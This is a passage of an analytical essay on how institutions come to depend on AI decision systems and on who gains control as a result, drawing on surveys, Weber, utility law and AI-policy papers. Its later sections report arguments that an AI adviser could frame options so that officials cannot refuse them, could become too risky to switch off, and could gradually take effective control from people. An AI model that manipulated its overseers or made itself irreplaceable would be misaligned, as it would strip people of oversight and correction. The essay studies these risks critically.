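| Share of alerts that are correct | 18% | 35% |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 300 |

To the investigators, the update looks like an improvement. They have less than half as many alerts to deal with, and twice the proportion are real. But the number of missed frauds has tripled, and this is the one row they can't fill in from their own work. They could check a random sample of the payments that raised no alert, but only about one in 3,300 of those is a fraud, so the sample would have to be very large. Customers who lose money will eventually complain, but money laundering often has no such victim, so the bank may never find out what it missed.

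The gain from AI in this field is hard to establish. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), the most extensive recent survey, covers 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. Among the financial firms, 57 per cent were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, and 31 per cent of regulators were piloting or using it to watch markets for misconduct. These adoption rates don't measure how many more frauds anyone caught. Asked about AI in general, 55 per cent of firms, and 76 per cent of the largest, said its value was difficult to measure.

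PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reported that 69 per cent of the survey's respondents relied on OpenAI, but the survey recorded only use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 423 organisations, or 68.8 per cent of those that answered, listed OpenAI among their model providers. Respondents could name several providers, and 47 per cent named Google. A bank where staff draft emails with ChatGPT counts the same as a bank that could not approve a loan without it. The figure also isn't specific to fraud detection, for which many banks use older kinds of machine learning that they may have built themselves.

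The survey does show that many institutions share a supplier. OpenAI's models were in use at 76 per cent of financial firms and 48 per cent of regulators. If a regulator and the banks it supervises use the same model to look for misconduct, they may overlook the same things. This is an inference, since the survey does not match providers to tasks. Meanwhile, 24 per cent of regulators used no such model at all and may struggle to check the firms that do.

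The evidence on what banks give up is expert opinion. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman of MIT observe that banks tend to put AI where it filters a large volume of activity before staff see any of it, and that they have cut back the earlier manual or rule-based routes. Continuity plans still describe manual reviews and alternative queues, but Galletti and Goldman ask whether banks could run these at full scale with their current staff. Traditional financial firms seem to share the worry. In the Cambridge survey, 60 per cent of them named the loss of human oversight as a risk, compared with 42 per cent of regulators.

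Galletti and Goldman expect that if the system stopped, fraud checks would stall, money-laundering alerts would go missing and loan approvals would freeze. They note that HSBC uses AI to analyse hundreds of millions of transactions a month. Reviewing each one by hand for one minute would take about 11,000 full-time staff for every hundred million transactions. A bank would instead go back to simple rules, such as stopping all large transfers to new accounts, and accept more fraud and more angry customers. It might also have to do this while the system is still running, if its risk team no longer trusts the output.

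Changing to another vendor is hard because the bank can't easily tell whether the new system is better. Testing both systems on past cases favors the old one, since most of the bank's confirmed frauds are ones it flagged. If the new system is good at finding other kinds of fraud, the test will mostly miss this, and its correct alerts may look like false alarms. Investigators can correct for this by following up the alerts that only the new system raises, but that takes months of extra work, and until it is done the bank is judging new systems largely by what the old one caught.

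Outside supervision could limit this influence, but supervisors often lack the information to do so. PYMNTS reports that only 24 per cent of the authorities surveyed collect data on the industry's use of AI, and that 43 per cent have no plans to start within two years. These surveys contain no documented case of a vendor changing what counts as a warning for its own benefit, but the customer would have difficulty noticing if one did.

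### Allocation

Allocation systems decide who gets something scarce and in what order. Someone has to choose the system's objective, and that choice determines who waits.

At the ambulance agency, the settings team makes that choice. Suppose that nine calls in ten come from cities and the rest from villages. If the system stations most crews in the cities, an ambulance takes 6 minutes to reach a city patient and 26 to reach a village patient. If it spreads the crews out, the times are 8 and 14 minutes. The average wait is 8 minutes under the first plan and 8.6 under the second, so a system that minimises the average will use the first, and villagers will wait 26 minutes instead of 14.

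Now let the system minimise a score that also takes account of the longest wait:

score = average wait + *w* × longest wait

The two plans tie when *w* is 0.05. At 0.04 the system keeps the crews in the cities. Raising *w* to 0.06 is enough to make it spread them out, which saves each village patient 12 minutes and adds 2 minutes for each city patient.

Arkansas is a real example, although its scoring program was much simpler than current AI. State nurses used to assess disabled people living at home and use their own judgment to decide how many hours of paid care each person should get. In 2016 the state gave that decision to a program, which sorted people into groups according to their answers to a questionnaire and allotted each group a number of hours. Officials defended it as more objective than the nurses. Many people lost hours of care, and the nurses could no longer adjust the result.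 A lawsuit revealed that the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, so some people received less care than they should have under the program's own rules.

When the state took away the nurses' discretion, it lost its main way of catching mistakes in individual cases. A nurse who saw that a patient's hours made no sense could only report the program's result. Whoever wrote the categories and turned them into code determined how much help people got, without having to demand or threaten anything. An error in the code had the same effect as a deliberate policy until someone went to court.

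Hospitals also use allocation systems for supplies. In September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene shut down an important medical supplier, and hospitals in the south-eastern United States had to ration sterile fluids and postpone operations. *Buying Back Decision Time*, an ASIS International article for security managers, credits three American health systems with staying ahead of the shortage by combining maps of supplier risk with AI dashboards and inventory triggers, which are stock levels at which a hospital starts to act, for example by saving fluids for urgent cases. The benefit is plausible, but the article gives no figures for operations saved. Setting a trigger is again a choice about patients, because a higher level reduces the risk of running out but postpones routine surgery sooner.

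Withdrawing an AI system is probably less damaging for allocation than for the other services. An institution without its ranking can still serve people in order of arrival, hold a lottery or keep using last week's list for a few days. These methods may be wasteful and unfair, but people still get beds and care hours, so the institution has an alternative to accepting a vendor's demands.

It does not protect the agency from the people the ranking favours. City residents who are used to a 6-minute ambulance will object to losing it, and their representatives will defend the present settings even if nobody remembers choosing them. So whoever controls an allocation system may have considerable influence even when the institution depends on it only modestly. That influence comes mainly from directing the system, and threatening to switch it off would add little.

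### Continuity

The last service is keeping the institution running when something goes wrong. An ASIS International article describes a 2025 pilot by the American utility Xcel Energy and the consultancy EY, which built a live computer model of the power network that combined grid data with weather feeds. During summer heat, the model predicted imbalances three to six hours before alerts came in from the field. The time from detecting a problem to deciding what to do fell from 28 minutes to 14, and the utility restored power to affected lines about 12 per cent faster. These figures are unusually specific, but they come from a single pilot, and the article doesn't explain what the company compared the results with.

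An institution that relies on such a model in emergencies may stop practising how to handle them without it. The article recommends quarterly simulations that use the model, which are a good way to learn how to respond to a heatwave but don't prepare anyone for one in which the model is down. To practise for that, the utility would have to switch the model off during a drill and accept a worse result, which managers may find hard to justify.

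The value of a continuity system also varies greatly over the year. Suppose losing it does the ambulance agency 1 unit of harm on an ordinary day and 100 on a storm day, and there are ten storm days a year. The average harm is then about 3.7 units a day. An agency that plans around this average will think of an outage as a moderate nuisance, but on a storm day the harm is about 27 times the average. Those are also the days when the agency can't train staff, move data to another vendor or argue about a contract.

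Timing matters as much to the controller as ownership. If the lease expires just before the storm season, the vendor can ask for far more than it could in spring, even though the system, the fallback and the law have not changed. The vendor doesn't need to make a threat, because both sides know when the season starts. The agency can remove much of this advantage by moving the renewal date to a quiet month and requiring the vendor to continue the service through any emergency.

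The Amazon cloud failure of 20 October 2025 shows what customers can still do when a provider goes down. A fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, apps and public services in many countries for much of the day. The fault began in the directory that other programs use to find one of Amazon's databases. Servers already running there generally stayed up, but for hours customers had trouble starting new ones. Customers who kept a copy of their database in another region could switch to it, although the copies took time to catch up with each other.

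The failure therefore most affected customers who needed extra capacity that day, as an emergency service would in a storm. It could also affect two companies with the same supplier and the same daily traffic very differently if only one had paid for a second copy. For an AI decision system, a second copy helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weak point, and in finance that may be hard to arrange. The Cambridge survey found that the three largest cloud providers serve more than 80 per cent of the industry, and that 88 per cent of the firms using Google's cloud also use its AI models.

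Outages are imperfect evidence of the power that dependence creates. They show the harm from losing a provider for some hours, when everyone involved wants the service back. A deliberate suspension could last much longer, and the customer would have to give something up to end it.

### Which service creates the deepest dependence

The links between a system's benefits and its controller's influence rest on evidence of very different quality.

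| Service | Gain | What the institution gives up | Cost of withdrawal | Controller's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Measured in exercises, claimed by commanders in war | Officials report retired software; lost practice is inferred | Observed for one component | Ownership is documented; its effect on decisions is inferred |
| Early detection | Adoption is measured, benefit mostly is not | Expert opinion | Inferred from volumes | Inferred |
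| Allocation | Mostly unmeasured | Documented in Arkansas | Inferred | Documented in Arkansas |
| Continuity | Measured in one pilot | Inferred | Observed in a cloud outage | Inferred |

For most institutions, early detection probably creates the deepest dependence. A bank that loses its fraud monitoring can't see the fraud it is missing, and may not know how dependent it is. The records it would use to build a fallback or test a rival also come largely from the system it is trying to replace. An agency that loses speed, by contrast, knows how many minutes it has lost and can decide whether to hire more dispatchers. This ranking is a judgment based on how the services work, because nobody has compared them directly.

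Speed could create more dependence for an institution with a fast opponent. If the ambulance agency had kept its staff, its old control rooms would work as well today as they did six years ago, because patients do not fall ill any faster than before. An army's fallback, however, can lose its value because of what an enemy does. If the enemy starts to find and strike targets in a minute, a headquarters that takes an hour may be useless even with every officer still in post and fully trained. The army can't then restore the fallback by keeping up its own skills. The Iran war doesn't test this case, because Iran was not matching the American pace of strikes.

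Continuity is better understood as multiplying the dependence that speed, early detection and allocation create. An outage in fraud monitoring matters more during a wave of attacks, and a ranking of patients matters more when hospitals are full. An institution that wants to know how much a controller could demand should therefore estimate its losses without the system in the worst week of the year, when it would have the least time to find an alternative.

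## The view that being indispensable is not power

A vendor can use the harm the agency would suffer in a storm week as leverage only if it can cause that harm. People who think that being indispensable is not power doubt that suppliers usually can. Many people have done work that nobody else could do and still had no say in decisions, and institutions have long relied on companies without obeying them.

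### Weber on slaves and officials

The classic statement of this view is in Max Weber's essay *Bureaucracy* (standard English translation, 1968). Some socialists of Weber's time expected workers to gain political power because the economy could not run without them. Weber replied that, by this reasoning, slaves should have been powerful wherever free people shunned work as degrading, because slaves were just as necessary there. In a 1906 letter to the sociologist Robert Michels, he wrote that "indispensability in the economic process means nothing, absolutely nothing" for the power of a class.

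The example doesn't fully support the letter's claim. Slavery shows that people can be both indispensable and powerless, but not that being needed never helps. In the essay, Weber concluded more carefully that one cannot tell how much power officials have from their indispensability alone, and has to look at each case.

Emerson's theory of power as dependence can also explain why slaves lack power over the slaveholders who depend on them. If field hands refuse to work, the slaveholder may lose a harvest, but the field hands may lose their lives. Their loss *L* is so large that the formula for the concession a supplier can extract, (*V* − *A* − *L*) / 2, gives a negative result, which means that the people doing the indispensable work make all the concessions. Emerson and Weber therefore need not disagree about slavery, but their followers disagree about AI vendors, mainly about how much a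 vendor risks by refusing to serve.

A vendor can refuse much more easily than slaves could. Slaves had to organise in secret before a refusal could hurt anyone but themselves, whereas a company's board can end a service in an afternoon. Weber's comparison fits the dispatch software better than it fits the company, because the software does the indispensable work and other people decide what to ask for in return.

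### An apparatus that works for anyone

Weber thought a modern administration was almost impossible to replace, because the public could hardly improvise a substitute if its trained officials stopped work. Yet he also thought it was easy to take over. Officials serve an office and not a person, so they will work for anybody who gains control of the administration. An occupying army only needs to replace the top officials, because everyone, including the occupiers, wants the administration to continue. Bismarck spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised to see them carry on unconcerned after he resigned.

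An apparatus can therefore be irreplaceable even though each person who runs it, up to the chancellor, is replaceable. If an investor bought the dispatch vendor and dismissed its managers, ambulance crews would get their instructions as usual the next morning, and the investor would inherit whatever influence the managers had. This supports the controller view, because it places the power with whoever is in charge of the system. But it also means that controllers keep their power only as long as nobody can remove them.

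Weber nonetheless described the power of a fully developed bureaucracy as normally "overtowering", because the ruler is an amateur facing experts. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials blocked them without having to threaten a strike. They ignored the decrees as an amateur's passing ideas.

Open defiance was more dangerous. Weber thought that only officials with money of their own could risk it, because the monarch could replace the others with any of the candidates waiting for promotion. In 1899 the Kaiser ordered some officials who also sat in parliament to vote for a canal. Those from the landowning nobility refused, and he suspended them only temporarily. By the same reasoning, a vendor with customers in forty countries could defy an agency more safely than one that earns most of its revenue from that agency.

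Weber never stated it as a rule, but his remarks suggest that being needed becomes power when the needed party can withhold its work or do it differently, and can bear the consequences. Slaves could refuse only at the risk of their lives, whereas Frederick's officials could neglect an order at little risk, so in practice the officials decided what happened to serfdom.

Rulers partly solved this problem by using experts to check one another. A prince would appoint a council, read the responsible experts' written opinions, hear the other members' views on them, and then decide. The agency could do the same by running a second vendor's system alongside the first and having staff examine the calls on which the two disagree. But Weber called the procedure cumbersome and said such councils disappeared once governments needed quick and unambiguous decisions. An institution that bought an AI system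 for its speed would have the same problem. If the systems disagree on one emergency call in ten, dispatchers have to decide those calls themselves, and by the agency's sixth year few of them know how to do so.

### Compulsion by the state

Every vendor operates under some country's law. Unlike ordinary customers, governments can order a company to keep supplying, take over its equipment, license its products, prosecute its managers or ban it from the market. In the United States, for example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. A company under such an order remains indispensable but can no longer lawfully withhold its work.

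Penalties have a different effect because they increase what the vendor would lose from a break. In the earlier example, the agency had a decayed fallback worth 40, the vendor stood to lose 20, and the vendor could extract a concession of 20. If a court could fine the vendor 40 for abandoning an emergency service, the vendor's loss from a break would rise to 60 and the concession would fall to zero. With a larger fine, the vendor would make concessions to the agency.

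Governments have started to use such powers on AI companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported in 2026 that the US government was finally regulating the deployment of AI models, "sort of". Its dispute with Anthropic the same year was a harder test of its powers. States also differ in how much control they can exert. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party can control the development and deployment of AI more tightly because of its grip on society and the economy.

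This does not help the agency much if its vendor is foreign. Weber's officials lived in the occupied country and presumably needed their salaries, so they kept working under the occupiers. The dispatch system may run on servers in another country, so a government that seized the vendor's local office might not get the software. The state where the vendor's engineers and machines are has the real power over it. If that state can compel the vendor, it becomes a controller itself, and the agency then depends on a foreign government instead of a company.

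A threat to ban the vendor is not very convincing either. Under a ban, the agency's patients would lose eleven minutes each, just as they would if the vendor left by choice, so the vendor may reasonably expect the government not to carry out the threat.

Even a government with full legal authority over a vendor may find that authority hard to use well. Weber thought that business was the one field in which private interests knew more than officials, since a company that gets its facts wrong loses money and may go under. He also thought that companies kept their secrets more safely than public offices did. He concluded that state measures in economic life very often turn out differently than intended. If a minister ordered the vendor to keep the dispatch system running and the system then began to fail, the vendor's engineers would know much better than any inspector whether they were really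 trying to fix it.

Courts may also stop the government. President Truman seized the American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed. Officials may also not want to act. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) observes that when a government treats AI as a source of national power, slowing down to preserve human skills can look like weakness towards rival countries. A government with that worry would probably also hesitate to punish its leading supplier.

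The argument from coercion therefore works well for a domestic vendor whose staff and servers officials can reach and whose work they understand, but badly for the agency's vendor. Many institutions that lease AI systems from abroad are in the same position as the agency.

### Competition and falling prices

Customers who can buy the same thing elsewhere don't need a government to protect them, and AI models are quickly becoming cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is based on the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level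 science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available. They initially fall by 66 per cent a quarter, a rate that would cut them 75-fold over a year. Two years later, they are falling by 32 per cent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium for a new ability until competition and better technology drive the price down. If they are right, a vendor with the best model has an advantage that fades quickly unless the vendor keeps producing better models.

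How much falling prices help an institution depends on the performance it needs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell somewhat more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year, while running the newest frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. An ambulance agency can manage with a fixed level of performance because its patients' medical needs do not become more complex each year, but an army that must match its opponent's latest system has to pay the rising price of frontier models.

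Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, more directly limit a vendor's power to withhold its system. A vendor can't remotely switch off a copy on the agency's own machines, although the licence may still restrict its use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. A year's lag would make little difference to the agency, whose system took five years to cut the typical response from nine minutes to eight. A model one year behind might delay help for each patient by about twelve seconds, compared with eleven minutes for the paper procedure. An agency that prefers a leading model can also choose between several, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes performance at the frontier as converging.

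Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, sees little appeal in staying with one vendor while prices are falling like this. But established vendors can cut their prices too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so open models threaten the makers of frontier models less than it seems. The agency might then have lower bills for years and never find a reason to leave, but it would be just as exposed if the vendor one day demanded something other than money.

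The main problem with the argument is that the model is only a small part of what the agency would have to replace. It would also have to move six years of data and rebuild the connections to every hospital that plans its staffing around the old system's urgency levels. In the earlier example, the cost of switching to a rival was 20. Suppose software accounts for 2 of this, and data, retraining and testing for the other 18. If the price of software falls 13-fold, the switching cost falls only to about 18.2, and the concession the vendor can extract drops from 12.5 to 11.6.

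Trust may take longest to rebuild. Dispatchers who have watched a system for six years know roughly when to doubt it. Its replacement may do better on every test, but they would have to learn its faults from scratch, and some patients would be harmed while they did. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of retries, checks and human approval around a model "the price of trust", and guessed that it would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Benchmark scores clearly leave something out, as Roodman and Bye accept. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

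Vendors also work to become part of their customers' routines. OpenAI has engineers who help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit OpenAI's models into their operations, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. This help makes a system more useful and probably harder to replace.

AI might eventually bring these costs down as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the view that future systems could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. People usually give this as a reason to expect rapid adoption. But a system that can fit itself into an institution that has never used AI can presumably also fit itself into one that wants to replace its vendor. The old vendor would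 then lose much of the protection that switching costs provide. The review also describes the opposing view, that regulatory approval and liability will cause delays however capable the systems are. For example, a health ministry would want to see trials of a new dispatch system, however quickly the system had learned the job.

For now, competition seems to limit what the maker of a general-purpose model can demand much more than it limits the company that has built one into a customer's work. Even the makers may face less competition than the price figures suggest. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* describes a few dominant providers rather than a broad market. Changing only the model can also be slow, as the Pentagon found when it set out to replace the one inside Maven.

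### Duties on public utilities

Most hospitals depend more on electricity than on their AI system, yet power companies do not run hospitals, in large part because the law limits what those companies can do. In many countries, a company with a local monopoly on supply has a duty to serve, which means it must connect any customer who pays the published price and may not abandon the service without a regulator's permission. Non-discrimination rules require it to treat similar customers alike, so it can't charge a hospital more because the hospital is desperate.

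Regulators also limit the price. Under a common method, they let the company collect enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose an electricity company has operating costs of $80 million a year, $200 million of capital and a permitted return of 8 per cent. It may collect $96 million a year, which is an average of 10 cents a unit if it sells 960 million units. A hospital might pay fifty times as much to keep its operating theatres lit, but the company isn't allowed to charge that much. The company therefore gains no concession from the hospital, even though the hospital depends on it enormously.

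Defenders of the controller view can point to the origin of these rules. In the 1870s nine firms controlled the Chicago warehouses that handled much of the Midwest's grain, and they agreed on their charges among themselves. Farmers campaigned for regulation because they thought the companies between them and their markets were exploiting their position. Illinois set a maximum charge, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), reasoning that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control. The case shows that a legislature can remove much of the power that comes from being indispensable, which is little reason to think the power never existed.

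The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose similar rules for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend borrowing from the law of networks and utilities, including non-discrimination duties and structural separation, which keeps a company that supplies an essential service out of businesses that compete with its customers.

A utility's duty to serve would stop a dispatch vendor from withholding service, but the vendor could still change the system. It could keep serving the agency at the published price while an update changed which patients waited longest. Electricity is a uniform product, and an inspector can check its voltage with a meter, but to limit a vendor's power to change a dispatch system, a regulator would have to review updates and objectives. It would need experts who understood the system about as well as the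 vendor's own.

Price rules would also go out of date quickly. If the cost of running a model falls 13-fold a year, a price that just covers the cost in January is thirteen times the cost by the following January. Refusals are harder to regulate than prices. A power company rarely needs to know what a customer does with the current, but an AI vendor may have good reasons to turn away certain customers or forbid certain uses. The law would have to allow such refusals, and every exception would give the vendor back some discretion over whom it serves.

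Utility regulation is also hard to reconcile with the argument from competition. Legislatures usually impose a duty to serve where customers have no alternative, and they often protect the company from rivals in return. If cheap substitutes are coming, that protection could keep them out, and the agency would gain more from rules that make it easier to switch suppliers.

### Slow adoption and human control

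Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades because it takes time for developers to turn new methods into products, for people to learn to use them, and for organisations and laws to change. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They think people and organisations can keep this control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

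On this account, institutions have time to negotiate better contracts and keep their dispatchers in practice. A later guide by the same authors adds that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, which gives institutions and policymakers many chances to shape what happens. The agency's director, for example, could refuse to close the last control room.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers after a year of rapid AI progress, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan accepted that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, which is consistent with the original essay's prediction that effects would be slow even if capabilities grew quickly.

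*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. Even if they are right, control by "people and organisations" could mean control by the agency, its vendor or a foreign government, and their essay's main argument, that AI will remain a tool, doesn't establish which. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, quoted in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, raised a similar question about the popular image of advanced AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He asked whether that country would be ruled by the company that owned the data centre or by the AI itself, and argued that people could still choose a less centralised path.

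Parts of the framework count against the argument from cheap models. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. The agency needs a product, so a cheap model with a high score may not help it much for some time.

The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed, partly because people measure different things. Stanford HAI reports that AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) finds that people are adopting it in a way so normal that it is boring. Neither measures how many institutions have let their fallbacks decay. A person who tries a chatbot can usually stop the next day without losing anything, so even a hundred million new users may represent very little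 dependence.

Even slow adoption would not prevent dependence. The fictional agency lost its fallback in six years, which is fast compared with the decades Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Their guide gives air traffic control as an example of a slow institution, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. The example supports their point that institutions adopt new technology slowly, but it also suggests that an institution may keep an old system for decades after it has good reasons to abandon it.

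## The view that in the end nobody holds control

An institution that keeps a system for decades despite good reasons to abandon it has lost some control over its own work, but nobody else has necessarily gained that control. The vendor may also be stuck with customers it can't drop and software it can't easily rewrite. People who think nobody ends up in control expect AI decision systems to reduce institutions' control on a large scale without giving it to anyone else.

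### Weizenbaum's computer and Kelly's printing press

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the early chatbot Eliza in the 1960s and later became a critic of his own field. In a passage from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was almost a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into a complex activity may be a commitment people can't take back.

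He also argued that post-war society did not need computers to survive, but that American government and business adopted them so eagerly that they became essential, though only to the form of society they had helped to shape. The fictional ambulance agency became dependent in the same way. It once managed with maps and telephones, but it has since built its service around the system and can't run that service without it. Nobody decided that the agency should depend on the system, and the director who closed the control rooms did so to save money.

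Kevin Kelly of the technology magazine *Wired* replied to Carr by copying out the passage with "printing" in place of "computer", and it still made sense. Kelly added that "writing" or "the alphabet" would have worked as well. Societies came to depend on all of these, could not go back, and lost much of their oral culture, yet Kelly thinks they came out better. On this view, there may be reasons to worry about AI, but the fact that it is indispensable and irreversible is not enough.

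Kelly is right about dependence, but the comparison with printing doesn't resolve the worry about control. Nobody can switch printing off or change the wording of every copy of a book overnight, and when a publisher goes bankrupt, its books stay on the shelf. A vendor can shut down a dispatch system or change how it works overnight. The dispatch system also sends the ambulance itself, whereas a book does nothing until a reader acts on it.

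Remote updates and off switches are a difficulty for the view that nobody will hold control, because somebody has those powers and they seem to favour the controller. It is also not always bad for a technology to have no controller. Nobody controls writing, for example, and few people mind. The argument is alarming only if it shows that even the people with the off switch lose the ability to get what they want.

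### Advice that becomes impossible to refuse

Financial authorities are a good test of this view because they have far more legal power than an ambulance agency. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes how such an authority could lose control of its own system in three steps.

The first is trust. AI starts on routine work such as checking compliance, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little damage. It performs well and costs less than staff, so senior managers give it harder tasks. The two economists compare this with the way people came to accept computers landing aeroplanes after distrusting them at first.

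Authorities come to trust the system because of its routine work and then rely on it in crises. Danielsson and Uthemann cite data showing that a typical rich country suffers a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If each year carried that risk independently, an authority that had used a system for ten years would have only about a one-in-five chance of having used it in a crisis year. It might have thousands of good compliance reports and no evidence of how the system performs in a crisis, when its performance matters most.

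The second step concerns AI that only advises, an arrangement an authority's leaders may choose so that people keep the final say. Danielsson and Uthemann think this safeguard is weaker than it looks. In a crisis, the AI tests possible responses on its own model of the financial system, which its operators may not understand. It then presents one course that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous. Officials have no real choice unless they can work out a third course themselves. The AI may even frame the options this way, as human advisers sometimes do, to stop its operators from choosing badly.

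Finally, switching the AI off becomes too dangerous. "In a sense, AI optimises to become irreplaceable," they write. An exchange can now halt trading when prices suddenly collapse. Once AI performs vital functions across many markets, such a simple tool may no longer be available, and the authority may judge the risk of a shutdown unacceptable.

The words "in a sense" matter because Danielsson and Uthemann give no example of a system that has tried to make itself hard to remove. They treat AI as a rational maximising agent because the idea fits economic theory. Their conclusion doesn't require a system to try. If managers keep expanding whichever system performs best and let go of the staff who used to do its work, that system will become hard to replace even without aiming to.

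The claim that officials can't refuse advice is less secure. The economists themselves say that in severe crises ministers take charge, parliaments change the law in emergency sessions and officials improvise. In 1992, for example, Sweden's central bank came up with the idea of splitting a failing bank into a good one and a bad one. Politicians willing to change the law that quickly can presumably also reject an AI system's advice. But they would still need people who can devise an alternative, and an authority that trusts its system may have stopped hiring them.

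In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, the same two economists leave out the claim about irreplaceability. They still warn that authorities may lose control, but now mainly because AI lets banks act faster than supervisors can follow. Crises that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They want authorities to adopt AI themselves, connect it directly to the banks' systems, and set up automatic facilities that might release money in a crisis, because committee meetings are too slow. They also recommend working with vendors in the authority's own jurisdiction, arguing that an authority can't exercise enough control over a foreign system.

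The recommendation about vendors is closer to the controller view, since it assumes that location and ownership still determine who is in charge. The recommendation about automatic facilities implies the opposite, since an authority that automates its emergency lending in response to banks' automated trading will find it even harder to do without AI.

### When everyone else speeds up

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, call this self-reinforcing dependence. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, other organisations need more AI just to keep up, which raises the pace again. The paper's argument mostly concerns competitors, but partners can have the same effect. If the hospitals around the ambulance agency adopted AI systems of their own and began revising their lists of free beds every twenty seconds instead of every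 hour, a dispatcher with a telephone could no longer work from them. The agency's fallback would get worse even if it kept all its staff, as an army's does when its enemy speeds up.

The next stage in Hendrycks and colleagues' account is irreversible entanglement. Essential infrastructure and markets can no longer be separated from AI without risking collapse, people have lost the skills to take over, and shutting the AI off would do more and more damage. They compare this with power grids, which no society can shut off without immense harm. But the comparison doesn't show that nobody holds control, because a society may still be able to steer a system it can't stop. Engineers adjust power grids all day long.

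They conclude that a long series of small, sensible decisions leaves effective control "in the hands of AIs", which is different from saying that nobody has control. A dispatch system that minimises the average wait has an objective but no plans for the agency. If thousands of such systems together move an economy in a direction nobody intended, it seems more accurate to say that nobody is in control than that the systems are. More capable AI with long-term aims of its own could have control in the ordinary sense, but then the danger would be close to an AI takeover.

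Hendrycks and colleagues offer a scenario but no measurements. Their own recommendations are one sign of the pressure they describe. They fear that dependence will erode human control, yet they advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because a force without the technology would be outmatched.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extending it from single institutions to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and so can't neglect people altogether. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

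A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes, so they can be less responsive to their citizens. A state funded mainly by AI companies would be in a similar position, as Hadshar argues. If it also used AI for policing and administration, it would have fewer employees who could refuse an order. In the ambulance agency's first year, a dispatcher who was told to neglect the villages could have objected, told a journalist or quietly sent a crew anyway. After the control rooms close, someone can change the settings to neglect the villages without anyone else's cooperation.

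Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society to correct another can shift the burden between them. For example, if people lost their wages to AI, the government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Their economic problem would become a political one, which they would have less bargaining power to solve.

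This can happen without anyone seizing power. Companies adopt AI to cut costs, states adopt it to keep up with rivals, and those that hold back fall behind. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. In a milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worst, AI activity drives up the price of land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, since the more such limits cost, the harder companies and states will try to get around them.

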